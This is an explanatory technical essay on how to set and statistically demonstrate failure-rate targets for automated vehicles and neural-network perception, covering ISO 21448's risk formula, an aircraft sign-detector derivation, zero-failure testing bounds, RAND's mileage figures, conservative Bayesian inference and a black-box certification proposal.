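Another part of Regulation 2022/1426 limits trade-offs between groups of road users. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle does not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. A vehicle that halved total deaths but doubled the deaths of cyclists at junctions would have a positive risk balance but fail the requirement for that scenario. The manufacturer therefore needs a separate comparison for cyclists at junctions, based on far fewer accidents.

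### From a death rate to a rate of hard braking

A limit on deaths per hour is of little use to an engineer training a network. ISO 21448, the car standard for dangers that arise without a malfunction, shows one way to turn such a limit into a limit on the car's behavior. ISO (2022) calls this subject the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) and includes dangers from both gaps in the specification and technical limitations.

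Suppose heavy rain causes noise in a car's sensor, the network reports an object that isn't there, and the car brakes hard. If another vehicle is close behind and its driver can't stop in time, the two collide and somebody may be hurt. The standard calls the rain a triggering condition and the hard braking a hazardous behaviour. Exposure concerns whether the car is in a situation where that behaviour can do harm, here with a vehicle close behind. Controllability is how well the people involved can avoid the accident, and severity is the extent of the injuries.

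An annex to the standard links these in a formula, which Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, reproduce and criticise:

*A* = *R* · P(E | HB) · P(C | E) · P(S | C)

*A* is the acceptable rate of a given harm, and *R* is the rate of the hazardous behaviour. P(E | HB) is the probability that the behaviour occurs where it can do harm. P(C | E) is the probability that nobody then avoids the accident, and P(S | C) is the probability that the accident is as severe as the criterion specifies.

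For example, suppose *A* is the EU's 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour and the other values are invented. A vehicle is close behind in 1 of 10 cases of hard braking, its driver fails to stop in 1 of 10 of those cases, and 1 of 100 collisions is fatal. Then *R* = 10⁻⁷ / (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01) = 10⁻³, so the car is allowed to brake for a phantom object once in 1,000 hours.

The annex then assumes that these events follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events that occur independently at a steady rate, and sets the validation target at −ln(1 − α)/*R* hours, where α is the confidence level. At 95 percent confidence this is about 3,000 hours without phantom braking, compared with 30 million hours without a death if the developer tested the death rate directly. The three made-up probabilities reduce the required testing by a factor of 10,000, so the argument can be no stronger than the evidence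 for them.

### What the formula leaves out

In the formula, the chance that the driver behind fails to stop depends only on whether a vehicle is close behind, but it also depends on how the car in front brakes. Suppose following drivers fail to stop in one case out of 100 when the car ahead brakes normally, but in one case out of 10 when it brakes at full force for no visible reason. A developer who takes the first figure from ordinary traffic data will permit ten times as much phantom braking as they should.

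Putze and colleagues therefore object that each probability should be conditional on everything earlier in the chain. For example, the formula needs P(S | C, E, HB) instead of P(S | C). The shorter version is correct only if each step depends on nothing earlier than the step immediately before it. That may be roughly true of some accidents, but not in general. Putze and colleagues also report that the annex does not explain the equation.

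They also object that the formula covers only one hazardous behaviour, whereas the same harm usually has several causes. In their example, an automated car is behind a truck with plates of ice on its roof. The car may fail to recognise the ice and so not keep a longer distance, or it may see the ice fall and swerve badly. Either mistake can lead to ice hitting the car and injuring its passengers. If a developer allowed each mistake to cause harm at the full rate *A*, the total could reach twice the acceptable rate.

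Putze and colleagues therefore add up the causes:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) · P(B | T) · P(E | B, T) · P(H | E, B, T)

Here H is the harm, T a triggering condition, B a hazardous behaviour and E a hazardous event, meaning the moment when the hazard and the dangerous situation coincide. The sum runs over every known combination of T, B and E that can lead to H. It counts cases twice when two causes occur together, so it is an upper limit on the probability of H, which is what a safety argument needs. But the inequality holds only if the sum includes every cause.

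Their remaining objection is that the annex treats exposure, controllability and severity as known from field data, as if they depended only on traffic, when they also depend on the car. An automated car that mostly takes motorways will spend more time behind trucks than one that takes back roads, and a car that can operate only in traffic jams will nearly always have a vehicle in front. A software update that changes how the car chooses routes could therefore change the permitted rate of a perception error, even if the perception network stayed the same.

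The standard's earlier steps don't help supply these numbers. In the initial risk evaluation, engineers need only decide whether severity and controllability are zero, and they don't consider exposure. *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze et al., 2023) points out that the standard gives no general reason why this is enough. It also notes that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behaviour", although the definitions of triggering condition and functional insufficiency rely on the term.

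Their corrections are mathematically right, but they give the developer more work, because every term in the sum now needs its own evidence for the particular car. Putze and colleagues leave how to obtain that evidence to future research. Yu and colleagues tried to obtain part of it for perception systems. They put missed objects and phantom objects into simulated traffic, counted any situation that ended in a collision as relevant, and used recordings of congested Chinese motorways to estimate how common such situations are. They cite the criticism by Putze and colleagues and add up the causes, but their formula still contains P(C | E) and P(S | C), without the earlier conditions.

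Another approach is to set the limit for particular conditions. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on analysing errors in automated driving, suggests an upper bound on the probability of a hazardous behaviour given a set of conditions. The analyst then combines this bound with how often those conditions occur. A developer could limit phantom braking in heavy rain, for example, so that thousands of hours of driving in dry weather would not hide a problem with rain.

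### Pai's derivation, from one sign to one image

Pai worked through the whole calculation for the aircraft system. That system has one behaviour to consider, failing to recognise a No Entry sign, and a simpler route from that failure to its effect.

The alert only backs up the pilots' own lookout, so the safety assessment treats a missing alert as a minor failure, for which the allowance is 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree divides this allowance among the parts of the system and assigns 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. An aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight, so the objective for each is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which Pai states per taxi operation. Most of these figures come from Dmitriev and colleagues' earlier study of the braking system.

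The system has about 1.2 seconds to classify 12 images before it has to decide. Detection must begin at 85 metres. At 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres in the 3 seconds allowed for the pilot's reaction and needs another 20 metres to stop. That leaves about 19 metres, which the aircraft crosses in 1.2 seconds.

At least 6 of the 12 must show a sign before the system confirms one, so it fails if it misses the sign in 7 or more. Pai assumes that every image has the same probability *p* of a miss and that a miss in one image makes a miss in another neither more nor less likely. The number of misses then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 12 tosses of a biased coin:

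P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, *i*) · *p*^*i* · (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*), for *i* from 7 to 12

C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The result reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. To leave a margin, Pai requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image, and the formula then gives about 5 missed signs in 100,000. So a network that is wrong about one image in ten appears to meet an objective 500 times smaller, because seven misses in twelve are very unlikely if the misses are independent.

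The permitted miss rate depends heavily on how many detections the system needs to confirm a sign. By the same formula, a system that needed 5 could tolerate a miss rate of about 0.17 per image, while one that needed 7 could tolerate only about 0.08. Dmitriev and colleagues had used a Poisson approximation to choose 5 detections and a miss rate of 0.19. Under the binomial formula, that combination would miss about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the objective.

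Nobody can observe the true miss rate, only the rate in a sample of test images. To decide how many images to use, Pai turns to Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent samples is likely to fall from the true value:

*n* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

Here *n* is the number of samples, *ε* is the largest acceptable difference between the tested and true miss rates, and *δ* is an upper limit on the probability of a larger difference. The highest tolerable miss rate, 0.124, is 0.024 above the required rate of 0.1. Pai uses half of that gap as a safety margin, so *ε* = 0.012, and sets *δ* at 0.001. The formula then gives a sample size of 26,393 independent images from a representative distribution. If the network misses no more than a tenth of them, its true miss rate is very probably below 0.112.

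Hoeffding's inequality requires more data than most methods because it makes no assumption about the distribution of the errors. Pai mentions that a normal approximation would need fewer samples, and with his figures it needs about 6,800. Both sample sizes assume independent images. A team that filmed 2,200 approaches and cut each into 12 frames would have 26,400 images, but far fewer independent ones.

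The derivation also excludes some failures by assuming a working camera, uncorrupted data and no other object that looks like a No Entry sign. Pai acknowledges that ignoring false detections in single images makes the requirements too optimistic.

### Twelve images of the same sign

The independence assumption is false, and Pai admits this. Successive images of one sign are nearly identical, so misses tend to come together.

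In the extreme case, the network either detects the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12. A miss rate of 10 percent per image then becomes a failure rate of 10 percent per sign, which is 500 times the objective. The confirmation rule does not lower this rate, because the other 11 images add no information to the first.

Even partial correlation can raise the failure rate substantially. In each row of the table below, the network misses 10 percent of images on average and so meets Pai's requirement. The failure rates are calculated from the rule that a sign is lost once the network misses it in 7 of 12 images.

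| How the misses fall | Signs missed | Compared with the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, with the same probability in every image | 0.005% | one quarter |
| 50% of images on one approach in 20, and 7.9% on the others | 1.9% | 97 times |
| All 12 images on one approach in 10, and none on the others | 10% | 500 times |
| Exactly 7 images on about one approach in 6, and none on the others | 17% | 857 times |

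In the second row, misses are still independent within each approach, but some approaches are harder than others, for example because of poor light. That difference alone raises the failure rate almost four-hundredfold. The last row is the worst possible case for a 10 percent miss rate, since every miss occurs on a sign that the system fails to confirm. Something like it could happen if a network often failed to recognise distant signs and succeeded only in the last few images.

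*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2021) addresses the same difficulty for a car that brakes for stationary objects, without assuming that errors are independent. The car needs only one correct distance estimate in time to brake, so it hits the object only if every estimate is wrong. However correlated the errors are, the probability that all the estimates are wrong cannot exceed the probability that a given one is wrong. The calculation therefore does not lower the collision probability to account for repeated estimates.

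In an example from Vaicenavicius and colleagues, the limit is one collision in 100,000 km. If the road has fewer than one object per 100 km, and the perception system fails on fewer than one object in 1,000 at a given distance, the collision rate is below 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ per km. The developer needs statistical evidence for both figures, and the chances of error allowed in the two estimates add up. For a limit ten times stricter and 90 percent confidence overall, they calculate that about 16,000 perception samples and 26,500 km of road data would give each test an 80 percent chance of success if the true rates were half their limits.

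The same caution can be applied to the aircraft by calculating a limit on *p* without assuming independence. Each missed sign requires at least 7 missed images, so the failure rate per sign can't be higher than 12*p*/7. To keep that below 2 × 10⁻⁴, *p* must be at most about 0.00012. Pai's limit of 0.1 is more than 800 times higher, and only the assumption of independence justifies the difference.

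The JRC guidance on automated vehicles restricts this kind of argument to cases where a dangerous failure requires several shortcomings at once and the system's architecture shows that they occur with some degree of statistical independence. A manufacturer may then split a risk criterion into smaller ones and test them separately. Shortcomings in two different kinds of sensor might be independent enough, but this would be hard to argue for errors across twelve frames from one camera, classified by one network.

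### Setting a requirement and checking it

Pai defends the assumption by saying that he uses the binomial model only to specify what the network must achieve. To verify that the finished system achieves it, he says, engineers must instead use realistic, correlated sequences of images. He also argues that the requirements meet the objective "by construction", because he derived them from it mathematically. In his account, random behaviour lies between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong, so requirements based on random behaviour describe the tolerable worst case.

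The separation is sound, within limits. Pai's requirements include the objective itself, that the system must miss fewer than 2 signs in 10,000. An engineer who runs the complete system on whole approaches and counts missed signs would find the correlated failures in the table, regardless of the assumption behind the figure of 0.1. Ladkin and Littlewood's advice to treat a whole series of inputs as one input leads to the same test. Designers still need a target for the network before the complete system exists, and 0.1 is a reasonable starting point.

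The claim about construction is much weaker. The derivation links 0.1 to the objective only by assuming independence, so if that assumption fails, meeting the requirement on single images does not guarantee meeting the objective. A network that misses every image on one approach in ten satisfies the requirement but exceeds the objective by a factor of 500. The last three rows of the table show that a 10 percent miss rate also allows worse cases than random behaviour.

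Strictly, the image requirement isn't necessary either. A network that missed exactly 6 images on every approach would have a miss rate of 50 percent and never lose a sign. Real networks are unlikely to behave this way, and in practice the miss rate per image is a good basis for rejecting a network but a poor one for accepting it.

Pai also limits the share of missed images in a sequence to 0.187, which is the average number of misses in the binomial model plus one standard deviation, divided by 12. If this limit applies to every sequence, it allows two misses but not three. A network with independent misses at the permitted rate would break it on about 11 percent of approaches, and a network that missed all 12 images on one approach in ten would break it on 10 percent. The limit therefore can't distinguish the first network, which meets the objective comfortably, from the second, whose clustered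 misses make it fail the objective by a factor of 500.

The argument therefore depends entirely on testing whole approaches. Such a test is feasible for this system, since about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign would support the objective at 95 percent confidence, and recordings and simulation could supply some of them. The number is manageable because the pilots are the main protection and the objective for the alert is modest. If the network were the only protection against a catastrophic accident, with an allowance near 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, nobody could run enough approaches to check the result directly. The developer would then have to rely on the independence assumption in verification as well, which Pai rules out.

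## How much testing a failure-rate claim needs

The figure of 15,000 approaches for the sign detector assumes that the complete system misses a sign with the same probability *p* on each approach, and that one approach has no effect on the next. The probability of *n* approaches in a row without a miss is then (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 5 percent for *p* = 2 × 10⁻⁴ and *n* = 15,000. A system that only just fails to meet the objective would therefore pass this test one time in 20, and a worse system would pass less often.

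### The zero-failure bound

In general, if a system at the limit *p* should have at most a probability α of passing, the number of trials must satisfy

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ α, so *n* ≥ ln α / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ ln(1/α) / *p*

The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. A developer needs about 3/*p* failure-free trials for 95 percent confidence (α = 0.05, and ln 20 ≈ 3.0) and about 4.6/*p* for 99 percent (α = 0.01, and ln 100 ≈ 4.6). For a function in continuous use that fails at a rate λ per hour, the chance of no failure in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*), so the same rule gives the number of failure-free hours needed, with λ in place of *p*.

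Ladkin and Littlewood calculated how much testing a claim at each SIL needs. The years in the table are for one unit running day and night.

| Level | Permitted failures per hour | Failure-free hours, 95% | Failure-free hours, 99% | Permitted failures per demand | Failure-free demands, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) | 460,000 | 10⁻¹ | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (340 years) | 4.6 million | 10⁻² | 300 |
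| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) | 46 million | 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,000 years) | 460 million | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |

These are the least demanding rates in each grade. At the strictest SIL 4 rate, 10⁻⁹ per hour, the test would take ten times as long.

A less strict failure-rate target requires much less testing. The target for the shutdown software at Sizewell B was originally one failure in 10,000 demands, as Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recount in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). Nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this target, and a review settled on one in 1,000. At 99 percent confidence, that change reduces the test from 46,000 demands to 4,600.

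A 95 percent confidence level means that a system whose failure rate is above the limit has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test. It does not mean that a system that passes has a 95 percent chance of being good enough, although Ladkin and Littlewood explain it that way. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that the two notions have "radically different meanings". Suppose an assessor tests 1,000 systems, of which 900 are just over the limit and 100 are perfect. All the perfect ones pass, but so do about 45 of the others, so nearly a third of the systems that pass are over the limit.

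### When the test produces a failure

If the system fails once during testing, the developer needs enough trials that a system with a failure rate exactly at the limit *p* would have at most a 5 percent chance of failing no more than once. Under the Poisson distribution, this means e^(−*m*)(1 + *m*) ≤ 0.05, where *m* = *np* is the expected number of failures in *n* trials, so *m* must be at least about 4.74. One failure raises the requirement from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p* trials at 95 percent confidence, and from 4.6/*p* to 6.6/*p* at 99 percent. For the sign detector at 95 percent confidence, one failure raises the requirement from 15,000 approaches to about 23,700, and a second raises it to 31,500.

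The team has to decide how many failures to allow before the test starts. Suppose it plans to allow none, sees one, and then extends the test to 23,700 approaches. A system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit now has two chances to pass, which raises its overall probability of passing from 5 percent to about 7.6 percent.

Zero-failure tests also reject many systems whose failure rate is within the permitted limit. A system that fails at half the limit passes a 3/*p* test only 22 percent of the time, and one that fails at a tenth of the limit passes 74 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, a system needs a true failure rate of about 1/58 of the limit.

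### The limits described in 1993

Two papers published in 1993 used this kind of arithmetic to argue that nobody could demonstrate the failure rates aviation requires before a system enters service. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. They assumed that the failure rate is constant and that engineers test the system at normal speed without looking inside it. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

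The requirement looks even stricter when expressed per input. Software that reads its sensors ten times a second handles 360,000 inputs in ten hours, so it may fail on at most about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ of them.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for functions that act rarely and are quick to test. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a function that acts once a day would need 1.3 years of testing to reach the same goal, and one that acts once a month would need 16 days. They expected few real systems to benefit, because functions that act rarely usually take longer to run and somebody has to decide whether each answer is right. An image classifier can process recorded pictures very quickly, but people still have to collect and label an independent picture for each test.

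Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. An observer who starts with no particular belief about the failure rate and sees the software run for *t*₀ hours without failing should assign a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) to it running for another *t* hours without failing. This probability is one half when *t* equals *t*₀, so an even chance of another 10⁹ hours without failure requires 10⁹ hours without failure first.

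A strong enough prior belief could replace some of the testing. But someone can conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that the software has an even chance of running a million hours without failure only if they thought the odds were nearly even before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini allowed that good engineers might build a system this reliable, but the engineers would not know they had succeeded until the system had been in use for a very long time.

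Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, said that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can do. They denied that their earlier paper had set a fixed limit for all software, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand, as some readers had thought. By 2011, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, and the main doubt was whether the test equipment could be trusted, including the part that decides whether an answer is correct.

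### Driverless cars and 11 billion miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the zero-failure rule to driverless cars. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

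| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if the test has no such event | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate of the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of showing it if the true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

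The best-known figures, 275 million and 11 billion miles, differ so much because the smaller one assumes that no one dies during the test. A car 20 percent safer than human drivers would have only a 9 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Over 11 billion miles, the same car would kill about 99 people, enough to distinguish its death rate from that of human drivers.

Kalra and Paddock assumed that the death rate per mile stays constant and that the human rate is known exactly. They point out that the human rate is an estimate and has been falling, so a fair comparison would take more miles. Their benchmark also covers motorcycles, buses and trucks on every kind of road.

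Testing a claim about crashes takes far fewer miles than testing one about deaths, because crashes are much more common. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a safety engineers' mailing list, read a figure of about 1 million miles from RAND's graph, a distance 100 cars could drive in a year. He argued that crashes may be the better measure, since seat belts and air bags will still stop many of them from becoming fatal. This assumes that a driverless car's crashes are about as deadly as a human driver's. A car that almost never hits anything when parking, but occasionally fails to see a pedestrian at full speed, would have a high death rate despite its low crash rate.

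### Splitting the claim

Developers can try to test components separately and multiply their failure rates. Suppose a car hits an obstacle only if two detectors both miss it, and each misses at most one obstacle in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss at most one obstacle in 100 million. At 95 percent confidence, testing each detector takes about 30,000 obstacles without a miss, while testing the pair directly would take about 300 million.

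The saving comes entirely from assuming that the two versions fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper explains why this assumption can fail even when separate teams build the versions without any contact. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version misses an input, that input is more likely to be hard and the other version is more likely to miss it too. Suppose one image in 100 is hard, and each detector misses a tenth of the hard images and none of the rest. Each then misses one image in 1,000. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same image only once in a million images. Instead, both miss one image in 10,000, even if their misses on any given hard image are unrelated.

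Testing can't easily confirm that versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, so that independent failures would coincide at a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰. If the true rate of coincidence were 10⁻⁷, engineers could test the system for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and keep believing a rate hundreds of times too low. Measuring the rate of joint failure would take about as much testing as measuring the failure rate of the whole system, which is what they hoped to avoid. Engineers can support a claim of independence for hardware by pointing to separate power supplies and enclosures, but they have no comparable argument for two networks trained on similar pictures.

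### Simulating rare dangers more often

Most miles of driving are uneventful, so a simulator that skips them can save a lot of time. In importance sampling, engineers draw test inputs from an artificial distribution *Q* in which dangerous situations are common. They correct for this by giving each failure the weight Pr(*x*)/*Q*(*x*), where Pr(*x*) is the probability of the input under the operational profile. Adding these weights and dividing by the total number of tests gives an estimate of the true failure rate.

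Suppose another car cuts in dangerously close once every 100,000 km, and the automated car crashes in one of every 1,000 such cases. That is one crash every 100 million km. Demonstrating this rate on the road would take 300 million km without a crash, but 3,000 simulated cut-ins without a crash would be enough.

The result depends on knowing how often cut-ins happen. If the true frequency is once in 10,000 km, the crash rate is ten times the estimate, and no number of simulated cut-ins will reveal the mistake. The simulation also provides no evidence about crashes that don't start with a cut-in. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, list importance sampling among approaches that typically need validated simulation models or similarly detailed inputs.

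Simulation is especially hard to validate for a perception network, because the simulated images must cause errors in the same cases as real ones would. If an engineer renders the glare on wet concrete slightly wrong, the error the test was meant to find may not occur. By 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on roads and simulated more than 10 billion. If simulated miles counted in full, Waymo would have been close to RAND's 11 billion.

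### Starting from a belief that the system has no faults

Bayesian inference lets an assessor use evidence from before the test, such as design reviews. The assessor chooses a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But few people can justify a whole distribution, and when a test has few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the details they invent.

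Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for much less. Someone might say only that there is a probability θ that the system has no dangerous faults. The method then considers every prior distribution consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion. In the worst case, a system that does have faults has a failure rate just above the limit *p*, where testing is least likely to expose it. After *n* failure-free miles, the probability that the system meets the limit is then at least

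θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*)

This is a special case of a theorem by Zhao and colleagues. The table applies it to RAND's limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

| Prior probability of no dangerous faults | Miles without a death for 95% Bayesian confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 472 million |
| 50% | 270 million |
| 80% | 143 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 94% | 18 million |

An assessor who thinks the failure-rate claim is as likely to be true as false needs almost exactly as many test miles as RAND calculated, and a more sceptical one needs more. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that high prior confidence could reduce testing to a feasible level. It can, but the saving is large only when the prior is already close to the 95 percent confidence that the test is supposed to establish. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road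 Testing* (2019) likewise concludes that the other evidence would have to support "very strong prior beliefs".

Without some belief that the system may have no faults at all, there is a limit to how far testing can lower the claimed probability of failure. Bishop and colleagues considered an expert who is 99 percent sure that a system fails on less than 0.0005 of demands but says nothing about whether it might be fault-free. Before any testing, the lowest probability of failure the expert can safely claim is 0.0105. This falls to 0.00057 after only 50 failure-free demands. But no amount of failure-free testing can bring it below 0.0005, because the most pessimistic prior consistent with the expert's belief assigns no probability to lower failure rates.

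The figures in the table also assume that nobody dies during the test. To allow for deaths, Zhao and colleagues replace perfection with an ambitious goal, such as a death rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers. They also set a floor on the rate, for example 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, because a tyre or engine can always fail. With these values and a 90 percent prior, their theorem implies that one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, more than three times the requirement under the ordinary one-failure rule. The increase is this large because the most pessimistic prior now places the assessor's 90 percent belief at the floor, where a death would be almost impossible, so one death reduces that belief to almost nothing.

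Incomplete records can also undermine the method. Salako and Muhammad studied logs that record when a classifier failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. They found that even attempts to use such logs conservatively can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

### Whether a learned function can earn that belief

Bishop and colleagues describe the kind of system that might justify a belief in perfection. Its function and design are very simple, and engineers have formally verified parts of its behaviour, so they may have got it completely right. Bishop and colleagues contrast this with a system that is obviously too complex to be correct but an expert still expects to fail very rarely.

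A sign-recognition network is much more like the complex system. Its developers usually know that it has faults, because it got some of the test images wrong. Their prior probability that it is perfect should therefore be zero, and under Bayes' rule no amount of failure-free driving can raise it.

They could instead claim that the network has faults but almost never fails dangerously, which the theorem allows. But a 90 percent belief that a car kills fewer than one person per 10 billion miles needs more support than the claim it is meant to help prove, and that support can't come from the road test itself.

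Zhao and colleagues look for evidence for the prior mainly in parts of the car that developers did not train. For example, a subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop might use no machine learning, so engineers could verify it by conventional methods. An assessor could then base θ on the share of similar systems, verified in similar ways, that turned out to be fault-free in long use. This argument is reasonable for the subsystem, but it supports a claim about the whole car only if the subsystem catches the network's dangerous errors. A monitor that has to recognise a pedestrian before it can brake has the same problem as the network.

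The record of similar systems would also have to be long. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer with no earlier opinion should put the probability of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A 90 percent prior requires eight successes in a row, and a 95 percent prior requires 18. For a method of building driverless cars, each success is a type of car that long use has shown to be practically free of dangerous faults, and it is hard to see how anyone could find eight.

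### A certificate for one failure in a billion

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a way to certify a neural network without hundreds of millions of miles of road testing or access to the network's parameters. A public authority would set an acceptable failure probability and a range of disturbances, such as glare or sensor noise, that the network must withstand. The developer would then use two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to check that the network's failure rate is low enough.

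RoMA starts with one image that the network classifies correctly, such as a picture of a pedestrian. It makes many slightly altered copies and, for each one, records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It then tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, it applies a Box-Cox transformation, which raises the scores to some power to make their distribution more symmetrical, and tests again. RoMA uses the mean and spread of the fitted curve to calculate the probability that a score crosses the misclassification threshold. gRoMA repeats this for many images, averages the probabilities, and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which Pai used for the sign detector.

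The fitted normal curve lets RoMA report much smaller probabilities than counting errors could support. If none of 10,000 altered copies causes an error, counting supports a claim that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. But if the threshold lies six standard deviations above the mean score, the curve gives a probability of about one in a billion.

Levy and Perl illustrate the framework with an automatic emergency braking system and a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour taken from aviation. They divide this allowed failure rate among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise, and describe how the developer would test each. The example contains no measured failure rate. They call it a proof of concept and leave certification of a real system to future work.

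There is good reason to doubt that the method could support a claim near 10⁻⁹. The highest of 10,000 normally distributed scores usually lies a little under four standard deviations above the mean, so the sample provides no evidence about scores six standard deviations above it. Suppose a particular pattern of glare makes the network fail on one altered copy in a million. A sample of 10,000 would miss that pattern 99 times out of 100. The sampled scores could then fit the curve very well, and RoMA would report 10⁻⁹ when the true rate was 10⁻⁶. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, which can lead to an unsafe system being certified.

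In a reported comparison with exact calculations on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, RoMA's probabilities were off by less than 1 percent. This is encouraging for claims of failure rates of a few percent, but an absolute error of one percentage point is ten million times larger than a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

A separate difficulty is that the margin in Hoeffding's inequality shrinks very slowly as the sample grows. Even if RoMA reported a failure probability of exactly zero for every image, a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99 percent confidence would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. Processing them at a billion images per second would take 73 years. Counting failures in independent trials would take 4.6 billion trials, which is 500 million times fewer but still impractical. Levy and Perl say that developers can work out the sample size in advance and call Hoeffding's bounds "notoriously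 conservative", but they do not discuss how large the sample would be at 10⁻⁹.

The choice of images matters even more, because gRoMA applies RoMA only to images that the network already gets right. If the network misses one pedestrian in 100 under ordinary conditions, the calculation leaves those pedestrians out. It would also leave out the sign that the taxiway network misses on wet concrete at dusk. The certificate therefore measures how reliably correct answers stay correct under small disturbances, which is only part of the failure rate that matters to a pedestrian.

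The units also differ, because RoMA's result is a probability per altered image and the limit is per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If one wrong answer could cause an accident, the limit per image would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

If the scores don't fit a normal curve, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of disturbances until the scores fit and marking the rest of the range as uncertified. The certificate might then omit some disturbances that cars commonly encounter.

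The framework is more convincing for modest claims. A margin of one percentage point at 99 percent confidence takes about 23,000 images. A regulator could use a test of that size to compare how well two braking systems tolerate a scratched lens. It is also sensible to make a public authority state the acceptable failure rate before anyone tests the product, whatever tool the developer uses afterwards.

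### Updates and reused test sets

When a network fails Levy and Perl's test, its developer retrains it on the disturbances that caused trouble and tests it again. Levy and Perl require a new test after every material update, which is also the cautious rule for conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the program. They saw no way to gain high confidence in a repair except to run the new version for a long time without failure.

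An assessor can carry over some confidence from the old version by judging how likely the update is to have made the system worse. Suppose the assessor is 95 percent sure that the old version met the failure-rate limit and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the update pushed the rate above it. Before testing the new version, the assessor can count on only 85 percent confidence that it meets the limit. Zhao and colleagues developed a fuller version of this reasoning, which requires a prior belief about how the failure rates before and after the change are related. Salako and Muhammad cite later work that assumes the change was an improvement. An engineer may be able to defend that assumption for one rewritten line of code by inspecting it, but for a retrained network the evidence has to come mostly from new tests.

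RAND's imaginary fleet of 100 cars would cover about 1.8 million miles in a month. If the cars had no crashes, that would be just enough to compare them with the human crash rate, but it is less than 1 percent of the miles needed to make the same comparison for deaths. A company with this fleet that updated its software every month and restarted the count each time would never finish the test for deaths.

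Reliability growth models are meant to spare engineers from restarting their tests after each repair. They fit a curve to the times between failures as engineers repair a program, and use it to predict how reliable the latest version is. The models generally assume that repairs work, at least on average. The gains get steadily smaller because testing tends to expose the faults that cause the most failures first. In data Littlewood and Strigini give from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extended a similar curve to their aviation target for one experimental program. They estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

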